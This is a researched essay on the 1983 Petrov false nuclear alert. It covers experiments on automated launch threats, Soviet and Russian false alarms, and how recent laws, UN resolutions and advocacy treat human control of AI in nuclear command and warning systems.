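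Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, people kept control of the launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants who read this version were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

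The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that omitted a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In both, each person read only one version of the threat. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament, who read both versions in random order because the sample was small.

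| Question | Public, first experiment | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Would Russia use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened? | 12.3 points more likely with automation | About 39 percent either way |
| Should Britain intervene with NATO? | Strong opposition rose from 10.9 to 20 percent | Support about 9 points lower with automation |
| Might Russia use nuclear weapons by mistake? | More than 13 points more likely with automation | No significant difference |

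The second public experiment mostly repeated the results of the first, but the effect on willingness to intervene was no longer statistically significant. Automation therefore made the threat more believable to the public but did not reliably change what they wanted to do. Legislators were more willing to back down from an automated threat, even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

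The result on accidents bears most directly on the Petrov argument. The public expected automation to make a mistaken launch more likely, as opponents of automation do, but the legislators on average did not. Schwartz and Horowitz think policymakers may have more faith in the testing a government would do first, and so may hesitate less to adopt these systems than some people believe. This is possible, but the lack of a significant difference among the 117 legislators does not show that they saw no difference. The answers also do not measure the real risk of an accident, since neither group was told how well the imaginary Russian system worked.

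Still, the experiments show an incentive to automate launch decisions. A system that fires on early-warning data is dangerous because nobody can reject a false alert, and it is useful for coercion largely for the same reason. Giving an officer the power to refuse would make the system safer but weaken the threat. Fear of accidents may even help the government making the threat, because an opponent who expects the system to malfunction has one more reason to back down.

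The effects were modest, however, and the scenario removed a major obstacle by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a real government would struggle to prove it had automated its weapons, because it would not share the source code, and that it might well be bluffing. They advise nuclear-armed states to strengthen their ability to retaliate after an attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has less need of a dead hand, although a state that wanted automation for coercion would still be tempted.

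## Whether Petrov's skepticism was typical of warning officers

How much the Soviet Union would have lost by replacing Petrov with a program depends on what other officers would have done in his place. If most of them would have rejected the alert, the episode is evidence for human judgment in general. If Petrov was an exception, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty, and an ordinary officer might have done no better than a program that confirmed whatever the M-10 reported.

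The shift schedule gives a rough measure of how lucky it was that Petrov was on duty. Hoffman reports that he commanded a shift twice a month, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) gives the shift length as 12 hours. A post staffed around the clock needs about 60 such shifts a month, so Petrov covered about one in 30. If no other officer would have rejected the alert, the chance of its being rejected was also about one in 30.

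Kania thinks another officer might well have trusted the system and reported a strike. She offers no evidence about the other officers, and the main source for this view is Petrov himself.

### An engineer among soldiers

Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. His colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have raised the alarm. His work lends some support to this view, since someone who has spent years fixing a program's faults has more reason to doubt it than someone who only reads its output. Petrov spent most of his time on the system's software, and according to TIME he had also helped design and install the facility.

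Petrov's remark about a civilian education is puzzling, because he graduated in 1972 from an academy for military aviation engineers in Kyiv. He may have meant that his training was technical and that his colleagues had trained for command. But technical training was common in his branch of the forces. General Smirnov, who later commanded the same forces, recalls that every unit had a department for combat algorithms and programs (Pozdeev 2019, *Zona otvetstvennosti* ["Zone of Responsibility"], a Russian memorial volume for General Votintsev). Smirnov had attended a radio-engineering school and then spent five years in a military academy's department of missile and space defense.

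Memorial volumes tend to flatter their subjects, and Smirnov does not say whether the algorithm specialists usually commanded shifts. Still, Petrov's colleagues were probably better able to question a computer than the phrase "professional soldiers" suggests, and a few may have known the software as well as he did.

The reason Petrov gave most often for doubting the alert, that it showed only five missiles, required no engineering knowledge. Other shift commanders had presumably also learned to expect a massive strike, so any of them could have noticed the discrepancy. His suspicion that the alert had passed its checks too well depended more on his own knowledge of how the software normally behaved. An officer without that knowledge might have had the same doubts but trusted them less and left the judgment to his superiors.

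Petrov knew his colleagues, but in the BBC interview, 30 years after the incident, he was guessing how they would have acted in a situation they had never faced. He was also inconsistent about how unusual his own conduct was. When TIME telephoned him in 2015, he dismissed talk of heroism as nonsense and said he had only been doing his job, which implies that other officers might have done the same.

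### What the duty instructions required

According to the BBC, Petrov was instructed to base his decision on the computer's readouts, and the observers who told him they had registered no missiles were only a support service. No rule limited how long he could think, though he knew every second of delay left the leadership less time. An officer who followed these instructions literally would have confirmed the attack, because the computer gave the alert the highest reliability rating.

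Forden and colleagues describe the center's task as validating satellite warnings, which implies that an officer could find one invalid. Both descriptions may be accurate. The instructions could have left the decision to the duty officer while telling him which evidence to use. Rejecting the alert would then have been within Petrov's authority but against his guidance, and a more cautious officer could easily have avoided responsibility by passing the warning on.

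His superiors do not seem to have considered the decision itself misconduct. Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him immediately afterwards, and Russia Matters reports that the investigators pressed him about not writing down the details at the time. This suggests that the service could accept an officer rejecting an alarm. But his superiors already knew he had been right, so the praise is weak evidence of what the service expected from officers beforehand.

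Little is known about what the rest of the crew thought. Vox's *35 years ago today, one man saved us from world-ending nuclear war* (2018) says that Petrov "and others on his staff" concluded that the alarm was false, which would mean that others shared his skepticism. In Hoffman's account, however, the operators looked to Petrov for a decision and then checked the equipment. The best-known accounts do not quote any of the operators, although there should have been plenty of witnesses. Hoffman puts about a dozen specialists under Petrov's command, and the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, puts 80 technicians and 40 officers in the control room.

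### Other Soviet and Russian false alarms

In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig wrote that false alarms "happened all the time." If so, Soviet officers must have dealt with many of them without starting a war, which makes Petrov look less exceptional. But Podvig added that the 1983 alarm seems to have been more serious than the others, so how exceptional Petrov was depends partly on what those other alarms were like.

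*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list on GlobalSecurity.org, gives some details. The table leaves out the alert of 26 September 1983 and a 1984 alert at sea that the list describes as very poorly attested.

| Date | False or mistaken warning | Cause | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | Chinese missile attack | Staff at the Irkutsk radar ran an attack simulator while preparing for an official visit | Not stated |
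| July 1978 | Missile attack, based on a real Chinese test | The program used a simplified border to save memory | The program corrected itself after 25 seconds |
| March 1979 | Missile flying from an American base to a Soviet city | A crew switched a reserve computer to combat mode with a test trajectory still running | Not stated |
| April 1980 | Strong interference at the Riga radar | The sun | Scientists confirmed a solar outburst |
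| August 1981 | Strong interference at the Murmansk radar | Equipment on a passing research satellite | Not stated |
| December 1982 | Strong interference at two radars | The sun | Not stated |
| September 1985 | Missile warning during a Soviet test | The program failed to recognize a Soviet missile at an abnormal height | Not stated |
| 2012 | Missile launch | Programs at different radar sites did not work together properly | Not stated |
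| August 2015 | False data from a radar near Moscow | Much the same problem as in 2012 | Not stated |

Podvig mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had its own "training tape" accident in the 1970s. Either the simulator incident of January 1978 or the test trajectory incident of March 1979 would fit that description. The March 1979 incident happened eight months before the American training tape accident.

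Only three of the six alarms before 1983 were reports of a missile attack. In two of those, people at a Soviet site had caused the alarm and could presumably explain it quickly. In the third, the program corrected itself before an officer could have done much about it. None of the three clearly required an officer to reject a persistent and unexplained report of an attack, as Petrov did. The list therefore confirms that false alarms were fairly common but provides almost no evidence about the judgment of the officers who received them.

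The list also differs from Podvig's account of September 1983. According to the list, the satellite data reached the early-warning system's command post, but no false warning went on to the higher command posts. The July 1978 alarm did reach those higher posts. If this is right, someone at the early-warning command post may also have declined to pass on the 1983 alarm, which would mean Petrov was not the only skeptic. But Petrov had already told that officer the alarm was false, so this would be weak evidence of independent doubt.

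Podvig also cites a semi-official Russian history that places the serious false alarm in July 1983. He suspects the date is wrong, which is more likely than a second alarm because the history's account of the aftermath fits the September one. If there were two alarms, another duty officer may have correctly judged a similar alarm to be false two months before Petrov, without becoming famous.

Most officers probably never faced a comparable test. The list has six alarms in the five years before 1983. Even if all six had reached Petrov's center, an officer on duty for one shift in 30 would have encountered one about every 25 years. Petrov said the 1983 alert was the first of its kind apart from drills and, as far as he knew, the last. Podvig's "all the time" presumably includes many minor alarms that the list omits.

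American officers rejected the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which shows that ordinary career officers can reject a warning when other sensors contradict it. In 1979, though, at least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off before the officers canceled the alert. Petrov had much weaker evidence against his alarm than the American officers had against theirs.

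### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 1,500 km on a course away from Russia. According to PBS, it looked to Russian radar crews like an American submarine-launched missile that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his "nuclear football", the device that connects the president with his military advisers.

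This alert tested a different level of command from Petrov's. The president received an ambiguous warning and did not fire, though he probably had good evidence that no large attack was under way. Geoffrey Forden points out in his PBS account that Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock and would have shown no mass launch.

The radar crews' decision to pass on the warning gives some support to the view that Petrov was unusual. An officer who reasoned as he did might have dismissed the report because nobody starts a war with one missile. But the rocket was real, and a single missile sent to blind the radars would be a plausible opening move. Passing on the warning was reasonable, so it does not show that the crews would have believed Oko in 1983.

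### Which near misses people hear about

The public record is a poor sample of how officers respond to false alarms. Officers who quickly dismissed one would have left little to write about, and those who believed one until a superior canceled it would have had good reason to keep quiet. The record therefore undercounts both groups, and nobody knows which is larger.

Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, even though the record is fragmentary. The record is still biased, because how serious an alarm becomes depends partly on the duty officer. If Petrov's first telephone call had ended the matter, historians might never have heard of the alarm.

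The best-known stories also tend to be about a person who disagreed with others. Vox pairs Petrov with Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962. In Vox's account, American ships were dropping depth charges, and two of the submarine's three senior officers wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. All three had to agree, and Arkhipov refused. People remember it as a story of human restraint, although most of the senior officers favored firing. Their situation was very different from a warning officer's, so their two-to-one split cannot be applied to Serpukhov-15.

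The absence of an accidental nuclear war is some evidence that the whole chain of command worked, though it does not show which officers deserve the credit. If such a war would have left nobody to record it, any later observer would find a history without one, however poorly officers had judged. But there would probably have been survivors who knew that a war had happened. Vox quotes a 1979 estimate by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that a full-scale war would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population. Famine could have killed many more people elsewhere.

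Alarms that did not lead to war can also help show how strong a warning system is. Suppose that a false alarm must get past three checks to cause a war. If each check fails half the time, about four in ten stopped alarms would have got past the first check. If each check fails one time in ten, only about one in ten would have. A complete list of stopped alarms could therefore distinguish a weak system from a strong one, even if only people in a world without nuclear war could read it. The published lists are incomplete and probably include too many alarms that got past the early checks.

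Petrov was probably less unusual in doubting the alert than in rejecting it so early and so firmly. He doubted it mainly because of training that other officers shared, and the instructions seem to have left the decision to the duty officer. His knowledge of the software set him apart, and it may have given him the confidence to call the alarm false before the crew had finished checking the system. If that knowledge made the difference, it is a reason to put people who understand a system's faults on duty, since a military can train and select for this.

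### Records that would settle the question

The shift logs from Serpukhov-15 would be the most direct evidence of how other officers behaved. For each alarm, a researcher would need the computer's reliability rating, the officer's first report and how long it took, and the officer's training. The logs would also show whether there was a separate alarm in July 1983. They may be of little use for the night of 26 September, because Petrov did not keep the log properly.

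The files of the 1983 inquiry could fill part of that gap if the investigators questioned the crew. Statements taken within days would be much better evidence than interviews given decades later, especially if the operators said what they had thought before Petrov announced his decision. The investigators may also have asked other shift commanders how they would have handled the alarm. Recollections from former colleagues would help too, and the memorial volume for Votintsev includes some from people who served with him. Its chapter on the missile-warning system is more than 130 pages long.

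Exercise results could provide the best comparison, because many officers would have faced the same simulated alarm. For example, if 18 of 20 officers had rejected a realistic false alert, researchers could be 95 percent confident that at least two-thirds of similar officers would do so. But the exercises would have to include false alerts, because an officer who confirmed every alarm would have scored perfectly if instructors simulated only real attacks.

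## The episode in campaigns, laws and agreements on human control

Campaigners have not had such records, and they mostly tell the story as Petrov told it to journalists. In September 2018, on the 35th anniversary of the false alert, the Future of Life Institute gave him its Future of Life Award, a year after his death. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Its president, Max Tegmark, had argued in 2015 that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol.

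Writers have used the episode to support several policies. It appears more often in commentary than in official texts. Neither the main American law on AI and nuclear weapons nor the main UN resolution mentions it.

### Who tells the story, and for what purpose

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) uses the episode to teach about nuclear risk in general. Its *The Man Who Saved the World* is a short account in Heroes and Hiccups, a collection of near misses and oddities that NTI promotes to film and television makers. NTI makes no demand about AI in the account. It did make one in a September 2026 article on safety reviews, where the phrase "numerous close calls" links to the same collection.

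In a June 2025 Chatham House article, Marion Messmer cites the 1983 alert in urging all nuclear-armed states to join the American and Chinese presidents in keeping AI out of launch decisions, or at least to make separate statements to that effect. Messmer also calls for new talks on strategic stability that cover AI in military systems generally.

The example does not quite match the main demand, because the 1983 error occurred at the assessment step, and an agreement about launch decisions would not have affected the computer that made it. The proposed talks could address such errors, though Messmer does not say what they should conclude.

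More dramatic versions of the episode appear for its anniversary on 26 September. In the newsletter post *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day*, Matey-Coste (2026) calls Petrov's heroism "more relevant than ever" and presents him as a soldier whose disobedience prevented a world war.

Other advocates in 2026 drew on newer evidence. In July the Vatican hosted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, for scientists, peace laureates, nuclear specialists and people from the AI industry. Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit, spoke there. In his prepared remarks, the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quoted American commanders on their growing use of AI. He warned that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight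 of both war plans and the final decision.

### How the wording compares with the record

The table compares three recent versions of the episode on whether Petrov disobeyed, whether he could have launched missiles, and whether war would have followed if he had judged differently.

| Version | Disobedience | Power to launch | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI | He acted "despite protocol" | Not suggested | He "may have saved the world" |
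| Chatham House | He was "reprimanded for not following protocol" | Not suggested | He "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation" |
| Matey-Coste | He "disobeyed his orders" | A photo caption states that he "decided not to retaliate" | Soviet leaders would "presumably" have launched a counterattack |
| The evidence | He rejected the alert, apparently within his authority but against his guidance | He had none | Unlikely, though possible |

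NTI's phrase "despite protocol" has some support, since the BBC reports that Petrov was instructed to rely on the computer's readouts. NTI also correctly states that he "flagged the incident as a false alarm", whereas in many retellings he keeps silent.

Chatham House's sentence about the reprimand is more misleading. Petrov said the reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook. Keeping a log is part of protocol, so the sentence may be literally true, but most readers will take it to mean that the army punished him for rejecting the alarm.

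Matey-Coste attributes the reprimand to the logbook, but also claims that Petrov had orders to report any launch warning immediately and that Soviet leaders never received this one. The political leaders may not have received it, but the command posts did, through the computer's automatic message. If the warning went no further, the officers above Petrov probably deserve part of the credit.

Only the photo caption, from the picture agency Getty, implies that Petrov could have fired missiles. The mistake is easy to make, but it turns a story about assessing an alert into one about keeping a person in charge of the launch.

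NTI's "may have" is defensible on the question of war, even for a reader who agrees with Podvig, because a launch that night was unlikely but not impossible. The title of NTI's account is less careful, and Chatham House states the outcome as a fact. "Escalation" is a weaker word than "war", and a mistaken preliminary command would have been a kind of escalation, but preventing one would hardly amount to saving the world.

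The word "disobeyed" probably weakens the policy argument most, because a military cannot plan on having a disobedient officer on duty at the right moment. But it can give every duty officer explicit authority to reject an alert, which is closer to the position Petrov seems to have been in.

### What governments have promised

While discussing military AI on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement is not binding, does not define human control, and includes no way to check that either country exercises it.

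People often describe the statement as broader than it is. Messmer writes that the presidents agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. A photo caption accompanying Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, extends the agreement to the "authorization or execution" of a launch. If an AI system recommended a nuclear strike and a president approved it, that would violate Messmer's version but not the actual wording, because a person would still have made the decision.

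France, Britain and the United States made a broader promise earlier, in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" plausibly covers Petrov's job, which was to tell the next command post whether an alert was real. The promise does not mention AI, and would apply to any kind of automation.

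Governments have not always been willing to repeat it. Shanahan, a retired American general, notes that the US State Department put nearly the same sentence into the first draft of a declaration on military AI, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted the formula in a nonbinding "blueprint for action", according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024).

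The United States put its own policy into law in December 2024. In the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress first gives its opinion that AI offers opportunities to strengthen several things, including "early warning networks". It adds that the military must take particular care that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. It then declares a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and names three ways in which that could happen:

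1. through the way weapons systems function
2. through the validation of communications from command authorities, which means checking that an order is genuine
3. through the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"

None of the three concerns whether a reported attack is real. The third protects the human steps that carry out a decision the president has already made. The section sets no penalty or enforcement procedure. Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, says in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision ensures final authorization stays with people. Encode also acknowledges that the provision allows AI in early warning.

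### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which is broader than the American law. The resolution "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they will carry out those policies.

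The first of these provisions probably covers assessment, because assessment is normally part of command and control. According to Shanahan, American doctrine lists "situation monitoring" among the functions of nuclear command and control and defines it to include assessing information about events of interest. In its preamble, the Assembly also expresses concern about false or misleading AI outputs and about automation bias. However, it does not specify what oversight of an assessment would involve, so one officer who watched a screen and never rejected anything might satisfy the provision.

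The table shows whether a state could have kept each of these commitments while replacing Petrov with a program that confirmed or rejected alerts by itself.

| Commitment | What must stay under human control | Would it allow a program in Petrov's post? |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Probably not |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | The same | Probably not |
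| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Section 1638, 2024 | The actions that carry out the president's decision | Yes |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Only if someone still oversaw it |

The Soviet arrangements of 1983 would probably have satisfied all five commitments. An officer checked the computer's result, leaders held the power to decide, and launch crews had to turn keys. The commitments would therefore have protected some important safeguards, but they would not have prevented the false alert or required the army to fix the software.

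The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have or are believed to have nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

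The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text a few weeks earlier by a similar vote, 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Mexico was among the countries that proposed it. Japan abstained, citing the need to weigh AI's opportunities against its risks, according to *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025), a Japanese broadcaster's report republished by TRANSCEND Media Service.

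France and Britain voted against a resolution that takes note of their own promise. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement with Britain and the United States on that year's nuclear texts, describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons. The resolution begins by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, and repeats "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" several times. The three governments may have objected to this framing more than to human control, but their general statement about the treaty does not establish that.

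The best-known American objection was to a broader resolution on military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the committee also approved this resolution, by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar one in 2024, but this time it voted no, and its diplomats said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI." That position would plausibly apply to the nuclear resolution too.

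Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's following session, which opened in September 2026. States that have renounced nuclear weapons also took it up outside the Assembly. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports on the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On 4 December 2026 the treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of building AI into nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. The appeal may add political pressure, but none of the states that made it has a nuclear warning system.

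### Demands that reach assessment

Some advocates think a rule about the launch decision leaves out much of the danger. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative makes this argument in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which the group published in September 2026. She writes that AI used for intelligence, cyber operations and decision support could influence how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. She adds that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if the people in control relied on AI assessments.

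Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. She argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test new technology adequately.

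Of the demands made in 2026, the one for independent review fits the Soviet case especially well. An independent reviewer could have challenged the decision to put Oko into service despite its known shortcomings. But a review only helps if the government acts on it, and the Soviet military might have ignored an unwelcome report or kept the reviewers away from the software.

Shanahan makes a similar demand but includes systems further removed from the weapons. He wants governments to study AI in every system that might affect a nuclear decision, including conventional sensors, intelligence networks and language models that staff use for routine analysis. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed into them. He is particularly concerned that leaders might not know AI had influenced what they were reading.

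His most concrete proposal is that officials should have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a rule would take little effort, and it might have helped with the report on the Chinese ship. It would have made no difference in 1983, because Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer.

In September 2026, Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the principle of a human in the loop, "while necessary, is insufficient." Governments have not agreed on what it means or how to hold one another to it. He still calls first for the major nuclear powers to commit formally to keeping effective human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but he adds two proposals that would matter in a false alert.

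The first is for technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. Deciding which actions to block would be the hard part. In 1983, a firebreak could have held back the computer's automatic "missile attack" message until the duty officer had confirmed it. Petrov would then have been in the loop in the strict sense. But the firebreak would also have delayed the warning of a real attack, and an officer who rejected a true warning would have kept it from everyone above him.

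The second is for nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. This might reduce the danger of a false alert more than any rule about AI, but it would also require more of governments, which would have to change their war plans.

The Arms Control Association's November 2026 feature *AI and Nuclear Command* calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards." At the assessment step, a promise of human oversight could likewise become a safeguard if an officer had to compare each alert with a second sensor before confirming it. An inspector or an exercise could test that requirement.

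The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other global risks, published a related warning on 2 October. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up spirals of escalation, and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. All three could happen even if a human kept full authority over the launch.

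A leader who received hundreds of AI-generated assessments could face almost the reverse of Petrov's problem. Petrov had one high-confidence alert and very little else to judge it by, and more information would probably have helped him. The leader might have plenty of evidence that an alert was false but no time to find it.

### The case for AI short of the decision

US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, accepts the principle of human authority and considers it compatible with heavy use of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." In March 2026 his successor described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyze and interpret vast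 streams of data.

These statements show that Strategic Command is using AI for analysis. They don't show that AI assesses missile warnings, because the command has many other tasks, including planning. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear command systems.

Faster analysis can make a false alert less dangerous. A full check of Petrov's system took ten minutes. If software had done it in one, Soviet officers would have had the result about 28 minutes before a real attack would have landed, instead of 19. Leaders could have spent the extra nine minutes questioning the alert or waiting for radar. But "accelerate decision-making" could also mean deciding nine minutes sooner, before radar could check the alert. The benefit depends on a rule about how to use the time, which Cotton's assurance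 about authority does not include.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that no responsible nuclear power can hand the launch decision to a computer. But he says American planners should use AI to predict how adversaries would react. A model would combine profiles of Chinese leaders with assumptions about their goals, their forces and how much they had at stake. Commanders would treat its forecast as one input among several.

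Peters imagines asking the model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. It might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. He writes that if AI can make such predictions better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

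This proposal resembles Petrov's reasoning, since he too relied on a theory of how the adversary would behave. A good model of the adversary could similarly help a less experienced or more frightened officer. But such a model can fail by reinforcing its users' suspicions, as the Soviet VRYAN program did.

The larger difficulty is checking whether the predictions are better. Peters's condition is reasonable, but no country has ever used a nuclear weapon in response to an attack on one of its bases, so planners have no record against which to check a 10 percent forecast. If the true chance were 10 percent in each crisis, there would still be about a 5 percent probability of no nuclear response in 28 such crises. Planners could test the model on conventional conflicts instead, but success there would not show that it could predict how leaders behave when nuclear weapons are involved.
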